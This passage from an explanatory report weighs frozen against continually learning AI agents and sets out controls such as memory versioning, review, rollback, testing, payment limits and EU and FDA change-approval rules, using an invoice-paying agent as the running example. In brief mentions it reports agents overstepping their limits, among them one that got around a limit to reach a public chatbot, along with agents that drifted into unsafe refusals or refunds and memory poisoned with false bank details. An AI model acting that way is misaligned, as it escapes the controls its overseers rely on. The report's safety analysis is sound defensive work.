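where mₜ is the memory after t tasks and E averages over the memories that a stated kind of experience could produce. The memory may change, but the rule for updating it, the kind of experience and the limit T may not. If an operator clears an agent's memory after every 50 tasks, testers can run many complete histories of 50 tasks and learn about the whole period. If the operator later keeps the memory for 500 tasks, they have no evidence about the last 450. An average can also hide a few memories that make the agent dangerous, so testers should count bad histories as well.

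The third premise is true of the weights in most driving systems, but less true of everything else, such as parameters and maps, which can change between versions. Companies in both industries learn from live use, but deliver what they learn in the next version. This works well when the same lesson suits every copy. Cars across Phoenix need the same skill at yielding to cyclists, but two law firms may want their contracts drafted in incompatible ways.

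### Six conditions for a fixed version

Fixing a version makes most sense when a system meets six conditions. All of them are matters of degree.

| Condition | Trading algorithm | Automated vehicle | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated task | Sell 500,000 shares by the close | Take a passenger to an address | "Sort out this client's account", a request that arrives after the test |
| A bounded operating domain | Shares in five companies on one exchange | One city's streets, without snow | Any file, website or message that the task leads to |
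| Outcomes that can be scored | The sale price against the day's average, though this misses manipulation | Crashes per million miles, though this misses illegal passing of school buses | Whether code runs, but hardly whether career advice was good |
| Test cases like those met in use | Recorded prices, which do not react to the orders | Simulated and real roads, with few children chasing balls | Sample tasks, without the notes the agent will have written by its third month |
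| A safe way to stop | Cancel open orders, with some shares still unsold | Pull over, unless the car would block a junction | Leave a letter half drafted, but not a database half moved |
| Usefulness without learning after the test | A volume forecast that stays accurate for days or months | A ride, which doesn't require the car to know the passenger | Translation of a leaflet, but not a year of work for one client |

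Trading and driving meet the first two conditions well, mainly because people have restricted what the systems are for. Restricting the means a system can use matters as much as stating its goal. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report on how advanced AI might develop, gives the example of a reinforcement-learning system with internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Its task is clear and its score is exact, but it could bet that a share price will fall and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. An ordinary trading algorithm can't do this, whether or not its weights are frozen, because it can only send orders.

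Both industries have serious failures of their own on the next three conditions. A market reacts to the trader and to everyone else who trades the same way, as the funds discovered in August 2007. Rare road events are a different problem because there are so many kinds of them. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, puts the chance that the next event is of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of events. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events and 800 of them were the only one of their kind, the next unusual event has about an 8% chance of being a kind not in the log. A larger log lowers this chance but may never bring it to zero.

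As a partial remedy, Drexler suggests that a driving system could use a component that learned about people's behaviour elsewhere. For example, children who run after balls are rare on roads but common on playgrounds. This would broaden the system's training without experiments by each car on the road.

Trading and driving therefore show that even when test cases are incomplete or stopping is difficult, companies can run a fixed version, with mixed results, if they add outside limits, monitoring and staff who can intervene. That doesn't mean a fixed version is safe in those conditions. If an agent has incomplete test cases or is hard to stop, that is a reason to add similar safeguards, but not by itself a reason to avoid fixing the version.

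An operator can fix some of an agent's failures to meet the first two conditions by giving it a smaller job. For example, an agent that only matches invoices with orders, and can open only the two folders that contain them, has a stated task and a bounded domain. Failures to meet the last condition are harder to fix, because a smaller job may remove the adaptability the customer wanted.

### The case for learning before use

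Drexler argues that people expect intelligent machines to learn as they work because humans do. Yet a brilliant scientist who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve difficult problems, and most people would still call the scientist intelligent. AI developers routinely separate learning from use. Each released version can be a fixed piece of software, and the rewards that shaped a model in training play no part when it later does its job.

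The developer then does the learning centrally, much as Waymo does with its fleet's logs. With N copies, experience accumulates N times as fast as with one, and the cost of training is split N ways. Drexler's example was Tesla, which at the time was building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. A car that learned only from its own trips could not have competed with one that learned from the whole fleet's.

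He also proposes dividing general ability into services with bounded tasks. However capable a translation program becomes, its only goal is to translate the current sentence, so it gains nothing from acquiring money or preventing its own replacement. A separate service would handle improving the translator. When AI systems check each other's work, a further protection is to use copies that each handle one problem and retain nothing, which gives them less opportunity to develop a habit of covering up each other's mistakes.

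Fixed versions also make it easier to predict behaviour and assign responsibility. A clerk who knows that an invoice agent misreads handwritten totals can check those totals herself, but her knowledge may be out of date next week if the agent keeps changing. After a harmful mistake, investigators can run a fixed version on the same input many times to see how often the mistake recurs, and they can question the person recorded as approving that version. To rerun an agent that learns in use, they also need a copy of its memory from the time of the mistake. The developer, the operator and the customers whose feedback the agent learned from may share responsibility.

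Predictability is a good reason to freeze a validated model, but identical copies share the same faults, so an unusual event can trigger the same failure everywhere at once. Agents that learned separately might fail less uniformly, although investigators would then have many different faults to find.

Drexler doubted that developers would gain a compelling advantage from training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks. That prediction has held up less well than his point about separating learning from use, since large language models now hold conversations, write code and read contracts with one set of weights. His recommendation doesn't depend on the prediction, because operators can still give such a model a bounded job.

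Bounded services still need context. A service that reviews contracts will do poor work without a record of what the client agreed to last year. The operator can supply this in a file that staff maintain, and the service can remain fixed. But if the service starts writing the file itself, the file acts as its memory and the service is no longer fixed.

### The case for learning on the job

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents should keep learning throughout their deployment. They think that human-written data is running out as a source of improvement, and that human judges limit how far agents can improve, because a judge who rates an idea before it is tried can't reward a good idea they don't recognise. An agent that learns from the consequences of its actions doesn't have this limit. For example, a health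 agent could track a user's sleep, diet and activity for months and adjust its advice based on the results, which testers could not have seen before the agent was released.

Their proposal changes the agent's reward as well as its behaviour. Let g stand for measurements such as steps walked and hours slept, and let ψ determine how much each one counts. The process then has two levels:

Lower level: find the policy π_ψ that maximises the expected total of r_ψ(g)

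Upper level: adjust ψ to improve the user's feedback on π_ψ

If a user who asked to become fitter reports exhaustion, the upper level can give more weight to sleep and less to steps. Silver and Sutton hope that such adjustments will correct a bad goal before it does great damage, though they acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed. They also acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. This proposal disrupts a release gate more than a changing memory does, because the score the agent tries to raise also changes after the test.

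Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made a more practical case after spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten. A model would often begin to make good suggestions after he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. He compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving notes to the next. A human editor improves by noticing many small things that nobody thinks to write down.

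Patel concluded that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" and gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a human by 2032. People who replied to his essay questioned how often this is the main obstacle. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcasting tasks, and that agents usually failed at software engineering for other reasons, such as confusion. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, another reply, points out that once someone has worked out how to make AI do a task, that task is solved. A working method can therefore stay useful for years without improving.

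Researchers also disagreed about how hard the problem was. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel expected developers to release a first version that year, but wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025 that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

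The benchmarks of 2026 support parts of both positions. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) includes a database with disguised naming conventions that an agent has to discover while answering a series of questions. No developer could train this knowledge into a model in advance, which is Patel's point. At the twentieth question the database changes structure, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Across the benchmark's six fields, leaving earlier experience in the context worked better than mechanisms built for continual learning, and no system adapted reliably.

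*Continual Learning Exam* divides each of its 120 professional tasks into five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Feedback and revision raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system cleared 47.7% of all levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would clear about 46% of all levels and finish all five in about 24% of tasks (0.75⁵). The best system's scores are therefore close to those of a system that gets neither better nor worse from level to level. If the later levels are harder, however, a constant pass rate could conceal learning.

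These results make Douglas's prediction look too optimistic, at least for the systems tested. They also suggest that freezing an agent's memory would sometimes sacrifice less than Patel's argument implies, because the agent would not have learned much anyway. But the loss could be large for an agent that repeats similar work in one place, as the earlier gains from a record of past attempts showed. The kind of gain lost also matters, since an agent that starts closer to the answer but reaches the same result has only saved time. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a sequence of machine-learning research projects and measures separately how earlier projects affect the starting point, the search and the final result.

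Developers can avoid some learning on the job by training models before release. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes companies that build environments in which AI models practice using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He takes this as a sign that models don't yet learn like people, who wouldn't need to rehearse every program they might use. It also shows how much training before release can cover when many customers want the same skill. An agent still has to learn local knowledge, such as one client's preferences, after the test or get it from someone who already has it.

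### Whether a frozen agent can accept corrections

Freezing a model can also be unsafe. Silver and Sutton argue that a fixed system may become badly suited to a changing world, for example after a hardware failure or a pandemic, while a learning agent could adapt. A learning agent could also detect that its behaviour was causing distress and change it, whereas a frozen agent would repeat the mistake until someone replaced it.

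The usual reply is that the correction can arrive in a new version. Drexler adds that if developers correct each new error promptly, any one of N agents has at most a 1/N chance of being the one that encounters it. In practice, correction takes time. Suppose N agents each meet the same trap λ times a week and always fall into it, and a new version takes τ weeks. The agents will then have about Nλτ failures before the correction arrives. If each agent instead learned from its own first failure, there would eventually be N failures. The new version does better when

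λτ < 1

or in other words, when it arrives before the average agent has met the trap once.

If 1,000 agents share a fault that takes four weeks to correct centrally, and each encounters it once in 100 weeks, there will be about 40 failures before the correction arrives. If each agent had to learn separately, there would eventually be 1,000. But if each encounters the fault five times a week, central correction allows 20,000 failures. The reply is therefore strong for rare faults that all copies share, which cause many of the worst accidents in driving, but weak for faults that appear every day, unless the operator can switch the agent off until it is corrected.

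The calculation rests on optimistic assumptions about both approaches. It assumes that the new version works, but Austin's school district reported further violations after Waymo's first correction for school buses. It also assumes that an agent draws the right lesson from one failure. The customer-service agent that learned to give refunds had adapted to human satisfaction, much as Silver and Sutton recommend, and became less safe as a result. People may also express no concern because they don't notice the harm or because it falls on someone else.

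Some corrections don't belong in a new version of the model. If a client tells an agent never to contact a former employee, the developer has no reason to train this into a model that thousands of other companies use. An agent with frozen weights can obey the instruction at once because it is in the context. But if the operator clears the agent's memory every evening, the agent may contact the former employee the next morning. The objection is therefore much stronger against freezing memory than against freezing weights. An operator can also correct a fault without learning, by withdrawing a permission or changing the standing instructions, as OpenAI did before it restored the older GPT-4o.

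### Freezing the weights, freezing the system, controlling every change

People who want agents to be "frozen" may have any of three policies in mind, and the arguments above support them to different degrees.

Freezing the weights keeps θ at its tested value during use, while memory and the scaffold can still change. Most agents' weights are already frozen, so this policy would change little for them. It would prevent a single user's data from causing forgetting or emergent misalignment in the underlying model. It also seems to sacrifice little performance at present, since weight updates in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment added only about two percentage points to the success of agents that already had a record of past attempts. Silver and Sutton's definition of learning includes adaptation in context, so even their agents could run on frozen weights. But freezing the weights is not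 enough to preserve the test result, as shown by the coding agent that stopped refusing about half of harmful requests.

Freezing the whole system means that θ, m and s all return to their tested state before each task. The agent can still learn from its context within a task, but nothing it learns carries over. This keeps the system in use closest to the one tested, although inputs and the outside world can still change. It suits Drexler's translator and the invoice agent with two folders, but it would be a poor choice for Patel's editor, whose value comes from months of accumulated preferences. Trading and driving are also weak precedents for it. The UN debate about freezing AI software did not stop cars from receiving new maps, so forbidding agents any memory would be stricter than what regulators require of cars.

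The third policy, controlling every change, lets the weights, memory and scaffold all change, but each change must pass a check suited to the harm it could do. A note that a client prefers reports in euros might need almost no checking, while a note that payments no longer need approval should need a person's signature. This policy is closest to what the two industries try to do, with their material changes, approved software versions and retests. The repaired premises also support it best, because they allow change but require evidence about whatever may change.

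The number of changes makes the third policy hard to apply. A carmaker may release a new version every few weeks, but 1,000 agents that each write 20 notes a day produce 20,000 changes a day. If a person needs one minute to review each note, the reviews take 333 hours a day, the full working time of about 42 people. Most operators would not pay for this, and tired reviewers would soon approve notes without reading them properly. Controlling every change is realistic only if software can check most notes and reliably identify the few that need human review.

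## Which controls can be carried over to agents that learn

Software can sort an agent's notes only if someone has first decided which notes could do harm. In an invented example, a manufacturer receives about 100 supplier invoices each working day, worth €3,000 each on average. An agent reads each invoice, matches it with the purchase order and proposes a payment. It also writes about 20 notes a day on suppliers' habits. Halden Packaging, for instance, adds a fuel surcharge every winter, and another supplier splits each order across two invoices. These notes help the agent raise fewer needless queries.

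The same memory could hold a note, copied from a fraudster's email, that Halden has a new bank account, or a note that nobody objects to differences below 5%. Both look much like the useful notes. Some controls can keep such notes out, while others limit the damage they do or help staff repair it.

### Recording the whole system

A version number for the model alone would not reveal either bad note. The operator needs a joint record of the weights, the memory and the scaffold (θ, m and s in the earlier notation). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a European regulation think tank, sorts the changes that can alter a system's risk into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards and the organisation. The notation does not cover the organisation, but changes there matter too. If the clerk who approves payments leaves and her manager starts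 approving them fifty at a time, the risk rises even though no file has changed.

Memory is the part of an agent that changes most often. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds version control for memory to Google's Agent Development Kit. Each time the agent writes to its memory, ChronoMem adds the change to a permanent log, saves a snapshot of the entire memory and moves a pointer to the new version. The agent reads only from the version at the pointer. This doesn't make the agent less useful, and it takes little storage. If the invoice agent's memory takes up one megabyte, 20 snapshots a day add up to about 5 gigabytes in a working year.

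A record doesn't prevent harm by itself, but staff can use it to rerun the case after a bad payment. They can't do this if the developer has retired the model, because the firm can no longer run the weights listed in the record. The record should also list outside services. For example, if the firm uses another company's program to read scanned invoices, an update to that program can suddenly change the agent's inputs.

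### Resetting memory between tasks

If the agent's memory is reset to its tested state before each invoice, the original test results still apply. Clearing the notes of the coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied should restore its original refusal rate, but a reset can't fix a fault in the weights or the instructions.

Resetting an agent after every invoice erases everything it has learned. Suppose a firm handles 2,000 invoices a month, 15% of them depend on a supplier's habit, and a clerk spends six minutes on each of those if the agent doesn't know the habit. The resets then add 30 hours of clerks' work a month.

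The firm could instead reset the memory every evening to the last version that staff have reviewed. The agent keeps its note about Halden's surcharge once someone has approved it, and it can still learn during the day. Testers then only have to simulate single days of use, starting from a memory they can inspect. But a useful note is missing the next morning if nobody has reviewed it yet.

Operators should check what a reset function covers. Su and colleagues compare the existing tools. The rewind function in Google's agent kit restores one session but doesn't change outside systems or data stored for the user or the whole application. OpenAI's agent kit can remove recent items from a conversation's history. Google's Vertex AI can return a single memory entry to an earlier revision. None of these tools restores the whole long-term memory.

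An agent may also relearn what the reset removed. If it emailed Halden's false account number to a colleague before the reset, it can find the number in the mailbox the next day.

### Reviewing what enters lasting memory

The agent writes its notes to a waiting area for review, and a separate program sorts them. The program might accept notes about invoice layouts immediately but send a person any note that mentions bank details, approval limits or exceptions to a check. Sorting is easier if the agent fills in a form instead of writing free text. If the form has fields for the supplier, the type of charge, the months it covers and the maximum percentage, ordinary code can reject a 40% surcharge.

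*MemArchitect* (2026) describes a policy layer of this general kind, which manages privacy, outdated facts, contradictions and the origin of each memory. It reports that memory under these policies outperforms raw memory. Review may therefore improve an agent's performance as well as its safety, though this result doesn't show that a policy layer stops dangerous notes.

Good feedback is a poor test of whether a run should enter an agent's memory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) studies agents that save their "successful" runs and later retrieve the ones most similar to a new task. If an invoice agent skips a check, suppliers get paid, they send grateful emails, and the month-end close is faster. Judged by that feedback, the run would be saved as a success, including the skipped check.

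The agent should not review its own notes either. In Shao and colleagues' tests, agents built on leading models failed to identify and reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93% of the time. Judging a note is a different task from judging a tool, but the result gives little reason to be confident that agents would do it well.

A separate filter can greatly reduce the number of notes a person has to review. Suppose one note in 500 is dangerous, and the filter flags 90% of the dangerous notes and 5% of the rest. An agent writes 5,000 notes in a working year of 250 days, ten of them dangerous. A person checks the roughly 260 flagged notes, about one a day, and the filter misses one dangerous note. For the 1,000 agents in the earlier calculation, daily review time falls from 333 hours to about 17, but around 1,000 dangerous notes a year still reach the agents' memories. Reviewing notes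 at entry also misses those that do harm only in combination, as when an agent merged two severance offers into a promise to a third employee.

### Staged release and rollback

When the firm wants to replace the agent's model, it can first run the new model on the same invoices as the old one for two weeks, while using only the old model's proposals. Staff need to review only the invoices where the two models' proposals differ. The new model can then take over suppliers who account for 5% of invoices, then those who account for half, and finally all suppliers.

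CERRE describes similar practices among AI developers, who send randomly chosen users to an updated model or give selected organisations a private preview. These tests are common, but they can miss faults, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed one. A small stage also provides little evidence. If it covers 5% of the firm's invoices, or 100 a month, then a month without a bad proposal shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, by the rule of three. A two-week stage of any size will miss a fault that needs three months of notes to develop.

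In the EU, a staged release may also have legal consequences. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE warns that a strict reading would burden developers and a loose one would weaken the law. CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series in which the analysis appeared, and AI developers would benefit from the looser reading.

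Rollback is harder for an agent than for a car, because the agent has kept learning since the version to be restored was saved. Suppose staff discover that Halden's false account number entered the memory ten working days ago. Restoring the snapshot from just before that entry also deletes about 200 later notes, nearly all harmless. Deleting only the false note keeps them, but some may depend on it, such as a note that Halden now banks abroad. Su and colleagues restore the whole memory, so that its contents belong to one point in time. Staff could then put the later notes through review again.

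ChronoMem lets users describe the version they want in ordinary words, such as "before the email about the new account", and searches short descriptions of every change for a match. Su and colleagues tested whether agents then answered questions and summarised events as if the later information had never arrived. Agents did this substantially better with ChronoMem than with methods that relied only on prompts or on retrieval. A wrong match would restore the wrong memory, so a person should confirm the version before the rollback. ChronoMem does not reverse actions outside the memory. If the firm has already sent €40,000 to the false account, rollback only prevents further payments.

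### Testing a copy on fixed cases

The firm can also test the agent regularly on cases with known answers. It copies the whole system, stops the copy from writing to memory, replaces the payment tools with simulated ones and runs the copy on 200 test invoices. Forty of them are traps, such as a duplicate, a changed bank account or an amount just above an approval limit. The firm then compares the results with those of the last approved version.

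Regular tests work best when an agent changes gradually. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of language models every ten steps while the models trained themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks they had generated. The share of safe answers fell steadily, so a developer would have had many chances to stop the training. But their customer-service agent changed suddenly between two tests.

The number of test cases matters as much as the interval between tests. A fault that affects one query in ten would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of escaping a ten-query test like the service agent's, but only a 1.5% chance of escaping a test with 40 traps. The invoice agent handles about 100 real invoices a day, so running all 200 test invoices every night would triple its computing bill. Running them weekly would add 40%.

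An agent can also fail a fixed test because it has learned something correct. If Halden really raises its surcharge from 3% to 4%, an agent that has learned the new rate will fail an old test invoice on which 4% was an error. The fixed cases should therefore cover only what must stay true, such as never paying the same invoice twice. Staff can draw a second set from recent invoices and replace it every few months. The agent must not see either set in its ordinary work, or it may save the answers.

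### Limits on permissions, spending and irreversible actions

The controls so far depend on someone noticing a bad change. Runtime limits, like pre-trade controls and Waymo's onboard check, do not.

In the example, the agent has no password for the bank. It sends proposals to a payment program, which pays only accounts on an approved list that the agent can read but not edit. Invoices below €1,000 are paid without approval, up to a total of €20,000 a day, and a clerk must approve the rest. If half the invoices are that small, the clerk has about 50 to review each day. If staff check the bank statement every two working days, the firm can lose at most €40,000 between checks through payments made without a clerk's approval, regardless of the agent's weights or memory.

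A delay can make an irreversible action reversible for a while. If the program holds each payment for 24 hours, staff can cancel it during that time, but suppliers receive their money a day later. Deletion can work the same way if the agent can only move records to a folder that it has no permission to empty.

The case for such limits on agents rests more on this reasoning and on experience in other industries than on experiments. A test can show that a limit blocks a given action, but it can hardly show that no future agent will find a way around it. The OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September 2026 had gotten around one such limit. The limits therefore need to run on systems the agent can't change, and they need their own alerts.

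Losses can also build up from payments that each stay within a limit. Suppose the program accepts invoices up to 2% above the purchase order, and the agent learns that differences of this size never cause a query. If suppliers notice and all add 2%, the firm overpays by €120,000 a month, though no payment breaks a rule. The clerk's approval is a weak safeguard because, after a few hundred correct proposals, she may be approving them without reading. A monthly report of total differences would reveal the pattern.

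### Approving a way of changing in advance

When changes are frequent, an authority or a manager can approve the procedure for making them instead of each result. Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 43*) does this for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. High-risk systems include those for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, and safety components of some regulated products. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed them then.

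Suppose a program ranks job applicants and learns from recruiters' feedback. Its provider might specify that the weight given to experience can change only within a stated range, that error rates for men and women must stay within two percentage points of each other, and that the program may not use new kinds of data. The program can learn within those bounds without a new assessment. CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition allows more learning, but the provider has to assess more possible versions at the start.

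The rule has two weaknesses. For most of the listed purposes, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself and so approves its own plan. The rule also depends on an initial assessment that defines an intended purpose, which, as CERRE notes, general-purpose systems usually lack. It therefore suits an agent with a bounded job much better than a general assistant. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't one of the listed purposes, but its owner could use the same procedure voluntarily.

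The European Commission's *Article 15* has a related rule on feedback loops, where a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it "as far as possible", and address any loops that remain. The invoice agent could easily develop such a loop. It books a repair under the wrong cost code, the clerk approves it without looking, and the agent records the approval as proof that the code was right. The firm could break the loop by letting the agent learn only from a random sample of invoices that a clerk has coded independently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness rules. The words "as far as possible" also leave open how much bias a developer may accept.

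These rules have little practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The provision setting these dates doesn't mention the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives providers a reason to avoid significant changes to an old system, even when they would make it safer.

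The US rules for medical devices contain the most developed version of advance approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application for the device, and the manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new application for each. For example, a maker of software that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals and to release a new version only if it misses no more bleeds than the old one. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also sets out which changes still require a new submission.

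A change that follows its plan can still disrupt other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery, and others use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. An approved update improves the scores for elderly patients. The ward program is unchanged, but it now receives scores on a different scale from the one it was tested on, and its warnings may get worse. An advance plan should therefore list who uses the system's outputs.

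### Validating the learner

Advance approval has a counterpart in statistics, which tests the procedure that produces new versions as well as the versions. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let a learning system adopt a new policy only if

L(π_new; D_test, δ) ≥ V₀

Here L is a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance, D_test is data set aside for this test, and δ is the accepted probability of error, such as 5%. The user chooses the baseline V₀, which in the experiments was the estimated performance of the original policy. If the new policy fails the test, the system keeps the old one. The developer can therefore bound the chance that any one test passes a policy worse than the baseline, even without knowing what the system will learn.

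V₀ is itself an estimate, and if it is too low by chance, a worse policy can pass. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) avoids this by bounding the difference between the two policies:

mean difference − z · σ / √n > 0

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences, n the number of test cases, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose the firm runs the old and new versions of its agent on the same 300 invoices. The new version corrects 24 of the old one's mistakes and makes 15 new ones, a net gain of 3 percentage points. The standard deviation is about 0.36, so the lower bound is

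0.03 − 1.645 × 0.36 / √300 ≈ −0.004

and the firm keeps the old version. With the same proportions on 1,000 invoices, the bound is about +0.011, and the firm adopts the new one.

As with backtests, the test must become stricter as the number of candidates grows. If the learner may make 20 attempts, *Policy Learning with Abstention* divides δ by 20. This raises z to 2.81, and the version that passed on 1,000 invoices now fails. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that write N answers and return the one with the highest score. It chooses an N above one only if a bound that accounts for every candidate value of N shows an improvement. Otherwise, the model writes one answer.

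The risk from repeated updates adds up in the same way. The 2015 paper put the chance of adopting at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ at 5% and an update every night, the bound reaches 100% after 20 nights and no longer guarantees anything. Keeping the total risk to at most 5% over 250 nights requires a δ of 0.02%, and each test then needs more than four times as many invoices.

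The method works well in simple settings. Thomas and colleagues tried it on a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With their strictest bound, 900 recorded attempts were enough for a safe improvement, and an approximate bound needed as few as 50. The system wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, though the setting allowed 5%. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the same kind of rule for a driving system that learns. But the method can be too cautious to be useful. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) included the method in a comparison with settings that gave a confidence of only 10%, or none at all, probably because stricter settings would seldom have accepted a change.

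The method is harder to apply to open-ended tasks because it needs one score for each attempt, and a task like "sort out this client's account" has no built-in score. An average score can also hide rare but serious errors. An agent that handles 3% more invoices correctly would probably pass a test of 1,000 invoices even if it paid a fraudster once in every 5,000, because the test would be unlikely to include such a case.

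The method of Thomas and colleagues also judges a new policy from records of the old one, which saves the cost of trying it out. It gives each recorded attempt a weight, the product over all its steps of

π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

If the old agent chose an action half the time and the new one would choose it 80% of the time, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.6. Over 20 such steps, the ratios multiply to a weight of 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000, so a single attempt can dominate the estimate. An agent that writes code or searches the web may take hundreds of steps, many of which the old version would never have taken. Running both versions on test cases avoids the weights, but someone has to build realistic cases.

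Finally, the guarantee assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. Thomas and colleagues warn that otherwise it is only approximate, and mention that companies often retrain advertising systems daily because users change. An agent that keeps writing notes after the test weakens the assumption further. The firm could reasonably use the method for one narrow decision, such as when to query a surcharge, and rely on limits and review for the rest.

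### Where the invoice firm might draw the lines

The table is an illustration of how the firm could combine these controls. A hospital or a law firm would draw the lines elsewhere.

| Part of the system | May change freely | Changes only after review | Never changes during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing | The choice of model snapshot | The numbers within the snapshot |
| Memory | Invoice layouts, contact names, usual delivery days | Expected surcharges, split orders, any note that would lead to fewer queries | Bank account numbers, which the agent reads from the approved list and may not store |
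| Instructions and tools | The order in which the agent handles the day's invoices | The standing instructions, any new tool | The agent's lack of access to the bank |
| Controls | Nothing | The test invoices drawn from recent months | Payment limits, the fixed traps, the log, the rules that sort notes |

"Never" applies only to the agent, and only while it is in use. When Halden really changes banks, a member of staff confirms the change by calling a known number, then edits the approved list. The finance director can raise a payment limit between versions, after the same tests as any other release.

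The line between the first two columns is the hardest to draw, because the effect of a note depends on the other notes and on the instructions. For example, a note that Halden's invoices usually arrive without an order number could lead the agent to stop looking for the number. If the instructions send invoices without an order number to a manual queue where nobody compares the amount with the order, Halden's invoices would then escape that check. A filter that reads one note at a time would accept the note, because it looks like a harmless remark about layout. The weekly test on a copy of the whole system could catch the problem if one of the traps is an overpriced invoice with its order number in an unusual place.
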